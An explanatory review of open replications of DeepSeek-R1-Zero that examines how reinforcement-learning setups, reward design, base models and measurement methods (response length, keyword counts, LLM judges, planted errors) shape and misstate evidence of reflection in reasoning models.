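# How training choices affect reflection in open replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

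## What the replications are and how they train a model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. Conventional training for reasoning has two stages. Developers first take a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been tuned to follow instructions, and fine-tune it on worked solutions. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and a score determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. DeepSeek skipped the first stage and applied RL directly to the base model, an approach researchers call zero RL.

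In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The team gave it no examples of how to reason, but rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its reasoning inside a pair of tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and more of them contained checks and second attempts. DeepSeek called a sudden rise in the word "wait" in these passages an "aha moment". In the team's example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the first line.

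That story mixes accuracy, response length and reflection, which need to be measured separately. Reflection covers verification (checking an intermediate result or a final answer) and backtracking (dropping or revising an approach after an error or a dead end). Revision markers such as "wait" often introduce reflection and are easy to count, but a model can write "wait" and then continue as before. Response length is no better as a measure of reflection, because responses also get longer when the model repeats itself.

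*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek published the model's weights but not the training code or data. Within about a week, other groups had begun to rebuild the experiment on much smaller models. Four of the open projects, TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, use different models, problems and rewards but the same basic training loop.

### One training step

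The loop is easiest to follow on TinyZero's main puzzle, Countdown. In TinyZero's version, the player gets three or four numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. A valid answer uses each number exactly once.

A script inserts each problem into a template, the fixed text that surrounds every problem. Oumi (2025), an open-source training library with code derived from TinyZero's, reproduces the wording. The template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, then states the puzzle and names the tags for the reasoning and the answer. It ends with the assistant's first words, "Let me solve this step by step", and an opening "think" tag. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it will most likely continue with reasoning.

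The model then writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. They differ because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities. DeepSeek generated 16 rollouts per problem.

Next, a short program scores each rollout. CSDN's *亲手复现DeepSeek-R1-Zero实验完整解读*, a Chinese walkthrough of a TinyZero rerun, reprints the code. The program extracts the equation between the answer tags in the response's last line, checks that it uses every given number once, and computes the result. A correct equation scores 1. An equation in the right tags that misuses the numbers or misses the target scores 0.1, and a response with no readable answer scores 0. The reasoning does not affect the score. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. TinyZero's departs slightly from this definition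 because it gives 0.1 for a readable but incorrect answer. Oumi's reward function (2025), adapted from the same code, sets that partial credit to 0 by default.

The raw scores then become advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than expected. DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the other rollouts on the same problem as the yardstick:

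$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, two are correct, and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, each correct rollout would get about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rare. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

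Because of the division by the standard deviation, a small bonus like TinyZero's 0.1 for a readable answer can influence the model as strongly as a full point for correctness early in training, when correct answers are scarce. If five rollouts all miss the target and only four have a readable answer, the mean reward is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The four readable failures then get +0.5 and the unreadable one gets −2. They would get the same values if the four were right and the fifth wrong.

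In the update, the optimiser changes the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantages become less probable. GRPO uses clipping to limit how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting these probabilities. Most projects also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. The loop then repeats with new problems and the updated model.

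The replications also use two other algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older method that GRPO simplifies. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partly written response, and computes each token's advantage relative to that prediction. Like GRPO, REINFORCE++ has no critic, but it normalises advantages over the whole batch of problems instead of within the group of rollouts on one problem.

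### Why checking pays

Given the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target 65, a model might write 55 + 36 − 19 + 7 = 79, note that 79 is too high, and then find 55 + 36 − 19 − 7 = 65. Comparing 79 with 65 is verification, and abandoning the first equation for a second is backtracking. The model would have failed if it had submitted its first equation.

DeepSeek and the replications don't directly reward the model for checking its work, but training can still make checking more common. In some rollouts on this problem, the model submits the first equation it produces, while in others it compares the equation with the target and tries again. If the rollouts with checking succeed more often, their advantage is positive on average, and the update raises the probability of everything in them, including the words "too high" and the new attempt that follows.

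A little algebra shows what this depends on. Let a share $f$ of the rollouts contain a retry, let those succeed with probability $a$, and let the rest succeed with probability $b$. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a large group, the average advantage of the rollouts with a retry is

$$\frac{(1-f)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends only on whether retrying goes with success. When $a$ is greater than $b$, training favours the habit; when the two are equal, training is indifferent to it; when retries mostly lead the model astray, training suppresses them. The push also weakens as $f$ approaches 1, because a habit that nearly every rollout shares no longer sets any of them apart.

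When $f$ is zero, training has no retries to reinforce. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give this as their main explanation for why some models improve under RL and others stall. They argue that an outcome reward can amplify only behaviours that already appear in successful attempts, so the starting model has to produce them.

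The selection is also crude, because a GRPO advantage applies to a whole response. In *Mini-R1*, Schmid (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO and printed some of its successful outputs. In one, the model has to reach 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It begins with 55 + 39 − 16, which is a correct solution, but miscalculates it as 68 and labels it "too low". After another failed combination it tries 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in a different order, gets 78 and stops. The answer is right, so the response earned the full accuracy reward despite the arithmetic error and the unnecessary detour. In a milder case from CSDN's rerun, the model works out 173 − 92 = 81 twice before reaching 92 / 92 + 81 = 82. Both responses contain verification and backtracking by any reasonable definition, but some of it in each response isn't useful.

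### The four projects

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown and multiplication. They report that a model with 3 billion parameters developed self-verification and search, and that anyone can see this happen for less than $30. They released TinyZero as code and experiment logs, so its settings have to come from the code. The instructions for saving memory refer to a critic, which suggests PPO, the method Gandhi and colleagues used when they built their own experiments on TinyZero. Scripts in a CSDN walkthrough use a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, but they were adapted for graphics cards with less memory than the original ones, so TinyZero's own values may differ.

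SimpleRL-Zoo grew out of a smaller experiment, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described in a blog post on 25 January 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on 8,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used PPO with eight rollouts per problem. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%, and the team reported self-reflection in the responses after only a few steps. The team had developed much the same method as DeepSeek independently, since many of these experiments predate DeepSeek's release.

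A result on one Qwen model left open whether other base models would behave the same way, particularly since Qwen2.5 models already check and revise their work before any RL. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: six from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Mistral, one Llama and one from DeepSeek. They switched to GRPO and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for formatting. They took problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sorted them into easy, medium and hard sets of roughly 8,000 each to match the difficulty to the model.

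Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on scale in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, collecting about 129,000 problems in mathematics and general reasoning. They used a language model to estimate each problem's pass rate and discarded problems with a rate of zero or close to one. They trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO with no KL penalty. PPO has two settings that control how far back along the response credit for the final reward reaches, and they set both to 1. Each token's credit is then the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, so the final reward counts as much for an early token as for a late one.

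Hu and colleagues stress that their 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's own zero-RL run on the same base model in a tenth of the training steps. But the number of responses per step varies widely between projects. Each step of Open-Reasoner-Zero uses 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 in total, while each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512. The 32-billion model learned from about 9.8 million responses over 1,200 steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps.

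Xie and colleagues wanted problems whose difficulty they could control, so they chose Knights and Knaves. In these logic puzzles, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out which each one is. In one of their examples, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, her statement would be true and Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, which would make the whole "if and only if" statement true, and a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. Solving the puzzle by hand already involves making an assumption, finding a contradiction and going back, which makes it a natural place to look for backtracking. A program generates the puzzles, each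 with exactly one solution, and makes them harder by adding characters or using more complex statements. Xie and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters.

Logic-RL's main run starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. It is therefore not strictly zero RL, although papers often list it among the replications. The team also tried the base model but preferred the tuned one for its slightly higher test accuracy.

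The table compares the projects with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. "B" stands for billions of parameters, and a dash means the value is not listed.

| Project | Starting model | Problems | Algorithm | Template | Format reward | KL coefficient | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B | Mathematics, coding, logic | GRPO | Conversation with "think" and "answer" tags | Yes, same weight as accuracy | 0.001 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
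| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 base; main result at 3B | Countdown, multiplication | PPO | Similar, with the first words of the response supplied | 0.1 for a readable wrong answer | 0.001 (CSDN's rerun) | 1,024 (CSDN's rerun) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | GSM8K and MATH, about 8,000 per set | GRPO | Simpler for models weak at following instructions | None | — | — |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | About 129,000 in mathematics and reasoning | PPO | DeepSeek's, with extra answer instructions and an opening "think" tag | None | No penalty | — |
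| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Under 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles | REINFORCE++, modified | System prompt with the same tags | +1 if correct, −1 if not | 0.001 | 4,096 |

Some of these entries are more alike, or more different, than they look. Open-Reasoner-Zero has no format reward, but its scoring program reads only the text between the answer tags. A correct answer anywhere else earns nothing, so training still favors the format. Logic-RL has a large, explicit format reward. A correct answer in the right format earns 3 points in total, and a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5. The KL coefficient of 0.001 also has different effects in different rows. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so its penalty slowed the drift away from the base model but did not keep the trained model close to it. With a fixed reference,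 the same coefficient penalizes distance from the starting model throughout training.

The projects differ in nearly every column of the table, so comparing them cannot show what caused a difference in reflection. If Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses contain more backtracking than Logic-RL's, the cause could be the problems, the algorithm, the missing KL penalty, the format reward, the tuning of the starting model or some combination of these. Comparing the ten models within SimpleRL-Zoo is cleaner but still imperfect. Zeng and colleagues used the same training hyperparameters for all ten but gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models, because complex prompts had made training unstable.

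Zeng and colleagues described different changes in response length for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two reports. In their January blog post, its responses first got shorter, as the model stopped mixing program code into its answers, and then steadily longer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, it is the only one of the ten models whose responses did not grow notably. The team had switched the algorithm from PPO to GRPO, but the two reports alone don't show whether that change caused the difference. Attributing an effect to one setting requires an ablation, which compares two runs within one project that differ only in that setting.

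## How reflection is measured and whether it improves answers

Reflection has no natural unit, so researchers compare how much models from different training runs reflect by using indirect measures: response length, counts of words such as "wait", a second language model's judgment, or the model's reaction to an error planted in its reasoning. These measures can give conflicting results for the same run.

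### Response length

Response length is easy to measure. The training software already counts the tokens in each response, so researchers can plot the average for each batch over the course of training. But text that runs on without stopping also raises the average. Zeng and colleagues saw the average response from Mistral-7B-v0.1 grow during training, but when they read the responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

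They therefore track two more numbers. The truncation rate, which they call "clip ratio", is the share of responses cut off by the length limit. The stopped length is the average length of the responses that ended on their own. For most of their models, the truncation rate stayed below 5% while the stopped length rose steadily, so runaway repetition cannot explain most of the growth in length. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, the truncation rate was high and the stopped length fluctuated.

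Even a modest truncation rate can distort the average response length. Suppose 90% of responses finish on their own, averaging 600 tokens, and the other 10% are cut off at a 4,000-token limit. The overall average is 940 tokens. If training eliminates the truncated responses and changes nothing else, the average falls to 600, and the model seems to reason less.

Truncation also explains much of the confusion about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens. In an appendix to *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues trained it with both PPO and GRPO. Under both algorithms, the stopped length barely changed, and the average length fluctuated mainly because the truncation rate changed. The switch from PPO to GRPO is therefore unlikely to explain why the team's two reports describe this model's response length differently.

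Stopped length leaves out responses cut off at the limit during productive reasoning, so it understates growth when the limit is tight. No measure of length shows what the extra tokens contain. Xie and colleagues compared two Logic-RL runs with the same base model and algorithm. In one, responses became slightly shorter while accuracy rose, and in the other, responses kept getting longer without any improvement in accuracy. Length and accuracy therefore do not always rise together, but the runs also differed in hyperparameters and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison cannot show what caused either trend.

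### Keyword counts

A keyword count measures either the share of responses that contain a word from a chosen list or the total number of times the listed words occur. Raw totals rise automatically as responses get longer, so a rate per 1,000 tokens is safer.

The lists differ between projects. Hu and colleagues look for "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" and "however", and Zeng and colleagues add "rethink" and "try again". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out "wait" and "try again" because they often appear where no reflection takes place. Its 15 entries are more explicit, such as "re-evaluate", "double-check" and "go over the steps".

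Even the stricter list produces false positives. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model has to find the smallest multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. It plans to start with the smallest possible value and, if that fails, to increase it and "check again". The phrase describes a step in a search procedure rather than any reconsideration by the model.

Word lists are a less reliable measure of reflection when they include common connectives. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained three models from Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO and checked which words from a broad list of revision markers opened sentences at the end of training. More than 99% of these openers were "however". On models like these, a list that includes "however" mostly counts an ordinary connective.

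Keyword counts also miss reflection that uses other words. For example, "Let's see if this satisfies the second equation" contains no word on any of these lists. This is the main reason some projects use another language model to identify reflection.

### A language model as judge

A judge labels the behaviours in a response, using a written description of what to look for. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify backtracking, verification, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller steps) and enumeration (working through all the cases), and to quote an example of each. They reported the share of responses that contained each behaviour. Subgoal setting and enumeration are useful but are not reflection, so only increases in backtracking and verification are relevant here.

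The team compared this judge with their seven keywords over the training of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The share of responses with a keyword stayed low and almost flat, while the behaviours that the judge detected became markedly more common. The team read the responses that the judge had flagged, found that many contained no keyword, and concluded that keywords cannot capture reflection adequately.

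The printed examples support this only in part. In one, the trained model has to find a number *a* from facts about seven integers, including that the smallest and the largest average 42. It solves the equations and correctly gets 27. It then miscalculates some of the integers, checks the average of the smallest and largest, and gets 23 instead of 42. It writes "Let's try again" and, after another muddled calculation, settles on 27. This is verification and an attempt at backtracking, but Zeng and colleagues present it as an example without keywords, even though "try again" is on their keyword list.

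Their example of "implicit verification" is weaker. To find the angle between two lines, the model calculates a dot product and two magnitudes, once each, and divides. That is the standard method, and the response does not check any of it. The untrained model had replied that it did not understand the same question. If GPT-4o labels ordinary calculation as verification, part of the rise on DeepSeek-Math-7B may only show that the model learned to attempt the problems and write out its steps. GPT-4o's instructions could encourage such labeling, since they include the directive to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors".

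Liu and colleagues document what they consider a false positive from their own judge, GPT-4o-mini. A model asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4 considers 496, notes that it is not a multiple of 3, moves down to 492 and stops. The judge labelled this self-reflection. Careful human readers could also disagree about the label. The model tests a candidate, rejects it and tries another, much as a model does on Countdown, but it is also following a planned search, which Zeng and colleagues would probably class as enumeration.

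To reduce such errors, Liu and colleagues count only reflection that both methods detect. This excludes the 492 case, which contains none of the 15 keywords, and can exclude a stray "check again" that the judge rejects. It also misses reflection phrased without those keywords, which the judge was meant to find. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, a combined count could not have risen above the flat keyword curve.

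They also count the questions for which at least one of eight responses contains reflection, instead of counting individual responses. This makes a rare behaviour look common. If each response had an independent 5% chance of containing reflection, about 34% of questions would be counted.

#### When the judge gets the trend wrong

A judge with a constant error rate could still get the direction of a trend right, but Kou and colleagues found a case in which the error rate was not constant. They studied OLMo-3 RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained by RL directly from a base model. Its intermediate checkpoints are public. They drew 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint. Ten annotators with PhD-level training, who did not see the judges' labels, agreed on which sentences revised an earlier step.

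When the sentences are weighted to represent the models' normal output, the share of revising sentences is 1.3% for the base model and 15.9% for the late checkpoint, according to the human labels. According to the main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shares are 26.0% and 12.9%, which would mean that revision halved instead of becoming much more common. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, came close to the human labels, with 1.5% and 12.9%.

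The main judge seemed to agree fairly well with the humans overall. Its kappa, a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.64, close to the second judge's 0.71. But the trend reversed because the main judge's errors were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it marked revisions that the humans did not.

Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the 95% interval around the human figure for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a much weaker model than GPT-4o, so the audit does not show that the curves in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are wrong. But it shows that a good average agreement score is not enough to validate a trend. Validation requires human labels from the beginning and end of training, including labels for responses that the judge did not flag.

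### Planting an error

Keyword searches and judges are used to find reflection wherever it occurs. Kou and colleagues also tested whether a revision marker appears when there is something to revise. They took the opening steps of a correct solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both versions. They counted a marker within two sentences as a hit in the version with the error and as a false alarm in the version without it.

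The hit rate alone would be misleading, since a model that writes "wait" after every step would score 100%. The team therefore used a measure from signal detection theory, the standard framework for judging alarms:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. If the marker is equally common after right and wrong steps, $d'$ is 0, and the better the marker separates them, the higher $d'$ is. A second measure, the criterion, is minus the average of the two $z$ values, so it falls when the model writes the marker more readily in general.

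In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, "wait" followed 47.1% of the planted errors before RL and 73.7% afterwards. False alarms also rose, from 19.9% to 25.4%. Training made the word a more reliable sign of an error, with $d'$ increasing from 0.77 to 1.29. It also made the model readier to use the word whether or not there was an error, with the criterion falling from 0.46 to 0.01. Kou and colleagues had predicted before the main run that the word would lose its connection to errors, but their results refuted this.

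The share of instances of "wait" that follow a mistake depends on both these rates and how common mistakes are. If one step in ten is wrong, the rates imply that about 24% of the trained model's markers follow an error, compared with 21% for the base model, so most markers in both models follow correct steps.

The test needs no judge or human labels, but it covers only one narrow situation. It uses arithmetic errors, not flawed plans or misread questions, and places them in text supplied to the model. These errors may be easier or harder to question than the model's own mistakes during a normal response. The test also checks whether the model writes "wait", not whether it corrects the error. A model can therefore pass by writing "wait" and continuing with the wrong number, or fail by correcting the number without comment. Many Qwen-based replications almost never write "wait", so a score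 based on that word would be weak evidence of whether they notice errors.

### Whether reflection arrives suddenly

DeepSeek's phrase "aha moment" suggests a sudden change. The replications offer evidence on both sides, much of which depends on what each team plotted.

Hu and colleagues report a jump in Open-Reasoner-Zero around training step 680, when three measures began to rise faster: the reward, the average length of all responses, and the average length of correct responses that contain one of their five keywords. On some benchmarks they also saw accuracy and length rise in abrupt steps, which they call "step moments". The three measures track correctness or length, but not how often the model reflects. The evidence that reflection itself changed is that the team read outputs from before and after step 680 and found reflection more pronounced in the later ones.

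Xie and colleagues plotted how often certain words appeared over the first 1,800 steps of Logic-RL. "Check", "verify", "Let's" and "yet" all became more frequent gradually, without jumps. They found self-reflection, exploration and verification in the responses by step 10, and concluded that their training probably had no sudden aha moment. These habits were most likely there at the start, because ten steps is very little training and the main run began from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

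The two results don't contradict each other, because Logic-RL's steps are much smaller. With a batch size of 8, its 1,800 steps cover 14,400 puzzles, counting repeats. Open-Reasoner-Zero passes that number after about 113 steps, so Logic-RL's word curves stop long before the equivalent of Open-Reasoner-Zero's step 680.

A jump would not need a special explanation either. Suppose a single adjustable number in the model controls $f$, the share of responses with a retry, and let $a$ and $b$ again be the success rates with and without one. Under the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the share then changes at a rate proportional to

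$$[f(1-f)]^2\,(a-b)$$

At $f = 0.01$ the bracketed term squared is about 0.0001, and at $f = 0.5$ it is 0.0625, over 600 times as large. The share therefore rises slowly for a long time, rises quickly through the middle and then levels off, even though the benefit of a retry never changes. This is only an idealisation, because real models have billions of such numbers, and GRPO and PPO rescale the updates. But it shows that a steep section in a curve can come from steady selection of a habit the model already had, so a steep section doesn't prove that the model discovered something at that moment.

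### Whether reflection improves answers

Hu and colleagues found that, throughout training, correct responses with a reflection keyword were longer than the average response. They infer that the model uses the extra "thinking time" to reach correct answers. But a long response has more chances to contain any given word, even one unrelated to reasoning. If half of all responses had 500 tokens and half had 2,000, and every 100 tokens brought a 5% chance of a "however" regardless of what the model was doing, the average response would have 1,250 tokens, while the average response with a "however" would have about 1,600. The comparison also leaves out the accuracy of responses without a keyword.

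In Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned significantly higher answer rewards than responses without these words. Responses containing "wait" also scored higher, but those containing "recheck" scored much lower. Xie and colleagues suggest that "recheck" is a sign that the model is uncertain about its answer.

Xie and colleagues found that "re-evaluate" was associated with higher scores and "reevaluate" with lower ones. The hyphen cannot explain this difference, and they note that the unhyphenated form almost never appeared, so its score rests on very few responses. They explain the low scores for "recheck" by suggesting that the model writes it when it is struggling. Similarly, the model may write the words with good scores when its solution is already going well, so those scores don't show that the words improve answers. For example,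 it might write "Let me verify" after finding a consistent solution to a Knights and Knaves puzzle.

Problem difficulty causes the same kind of confusion on a larger scale. Models have more occasions to reflect on harder problems and also get more of them wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's incorrect answers to 500 MATH questions averaged about 8,200 characters, while its correct ones averaged about 5,000. The following invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Reflection helps on both easy and hard problems, but the model reflects mostly on the hard ones.

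| Responses | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 19 of 20 correct (95%) | 48 of 120 correct (40%) | 67 of 140 correct (48%) |
| Without reflection | 162 of 180 correct (90%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) | 186 of 260 correct (72%) |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that reflection costs 24 percentage points.

#### Comparing answers to the same question

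Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing responses to the same question. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero themselves and selected the questions that drew at least one reflective response in eight attempts. They then sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. They conclude that reflection does not necessarily mean higher accuracy when the trained model answers questions, but they leave open the possibility that it helps the model explore during training.

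This is better evidence than a pooled comparison, but "nearly half" is hard to interpret. If the model always gets a question right, with or without reflection, the difference is zero and the question counts as one where reflection did not help. DeepSeek-R1-Zero answers most MATH questions correctly, so there may be many such ties. The differences for individual questions are also noisy. With 10 reflective responses, 90 others and a true accuracy of 80% in both groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

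Comparing responses to the same question can still mislead, because the attempts themselves differ. Suppose half of the attempts at a question go smoothly, contain no reflection and are right 90% of the time. The other half contain an early mistake and reflection aimed at correcting it, and 60% of these end up right. Without the reflection, only 10% would have. The reflective responses are 30 points less accurate than the others, even though reflection raised their accuracy by 50 points. To measure the effect of reflection, an experimenter has to change whether it happens and keep everything else the same.

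#### Removing and inserting reflection

The simplest intervention is to ban words such as "wait". Before the model picks each token, the software sets the scores of the banned words to minus infinity, so the model can never choose them. Kou and colleagues describe one such method, NoWait, which bans 17 words. They also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that suppressing these markers does little harm to RL-trained models. This suggests that the words themselves are dispensable, but it is weaker evidence that checking is, because a model that cannot write "wait" can still write "this gives 79, which is too high".

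Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model used the word about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. The word no longer appeared in a sample of about three million tokens, while accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Training could have removed "wait" simply by favouring short responses, since nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward. The team repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and "wait" again almost disappeared. In a parallel run, they replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the fine-tuning examples. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2% with "Wait," and from 40.2% to 66.6% with "Next," so the gain did not depend on the word. But "Wait," was only a way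 to begin a sentence in these examples, so RL may have removed a habitual phrase that never led to any checking. The experiment does not show whether RL would also remove a "wait" that regularly led to a correction.

In the reverse intervention, Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and let the model continue. According to their main judge, the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the base model. If accurate, these figures would mean that the word itself triggers revision, and more strongly after RL. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive. The judge's kappa against human labels was only 0.3 in a check of 40 continuations, and an automatic method that looked for changed values found no effect but failed its own accuracy check.

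Another approach is to check whether the model changes its answer after first stating one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection in a trained model's responses mostly confirms the answer and rarely changes it. DeepSeek-Math-7B's response to the problem with the seven integers fits this description, as the model had already found 27 before it began to check. The survey also cites work with a more favourable conclusion, that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing.

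Kang and colleagues found that models became more likely to get their first attempt right when the training data contained reflective reasoning. If the same holds for zero RL, reflection during training could improve a model's answers even when the checks in its final responses change almost nothing. An experiment that only removes reflection from the finished model would not detect this benefit.

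## How the choice of base model affects reflection

Zero RL can make checking more common only if the base model already solves some of the training problems and some of its successful rollouts contain checks or second attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the first condition on six base models, ranging from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave each model 500 MATH questions, using the template that suited it best, and counted the questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. All six models produced enough correct answers for RL to reinforce. The Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead even of DeepSeek-V3-Base. This may partly explain why most replications start from Qwen2.5 models.

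The second condition is a matter of degree. A language model gives every token some probability, so no behaviour is strictly impossible. *SimpleRL-Zoo* uses 8,192 responses in each training step. A model that retries in 1% of its responses would produce about 80 retries per step, while one that retries once in 100,000 responses would produce about one every 12 steps. Rarer behaviours also grow more slowly. In the idealised case where a single adjustable number controls the share of responses with a retry, a share of 1% at first grows about 10,000 times as fast as a share of 0.01%, even if retrying is equally useful to both models. A run of a few hundred steps may therefore end before the rarer behaviour becomes visible.

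### Reflection before training

Liu and colleagues also looked for reflection in the six untrained models, using keyword counts and GPT-4o-mini. For the keyword counts, they sampled eight responses to each of the 500 questions at each of ten temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks tokens), for a total of 40,000 responses per model. They found reflection in nearly all the models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base.

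The result for DeepSeek-V3-Base matters most because DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from this model. Earlier critics had found reflection in the Qwen models used in the replications, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero could still have learned to reflect from scratch. DeepSeek-V3-Base is also an unusually plain base model, the least likely of the six to answer a question given without a template rather than just continue the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these models were pretrained on questions joined to answers.

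The printed examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base vary in quality. In a response about Pascal's triangle, the model backtracks, writing "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" before giving a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. In another response, it finds that a candidate solution violates a condition and goes back to look for an error. In a third, "Aha!" introduces a new trigonometric step, but the model doesn't check or revise anything.

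These examples show that the base model can reflect, but not how often it does. The team counted by question, which makes even rare reflection look common. RL still had a large effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same questions, and its correct responses averaged about 5,000 characters, compared with about 620 before RL.

Model families also use different words for reflection. The Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models tend to write "think again", and the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" in their responses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data. A short keyword list can therefore make one family seem more reflective than another only because it includes the phrases that family uses most.

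### Base models outside the Qwen family

If a base model already reflects, RL has less room to add reflection. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start and changed little during training, so their four models from other families are more informative. The team used GPT-4o to label responses to OlympiadBench problems throughout training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks before and after training, and includes Qwen2.5-32B for comparison.

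| Base model | Training problems | Prompt | KL coefficient | Accuracy | Reflection according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | Detailed | 0.001 | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | Detailed | 0.0001 | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification up three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Simple | 0.0001 | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification up three- to fourfold |
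| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Easy | Simple | 0.0001 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Low throughout |
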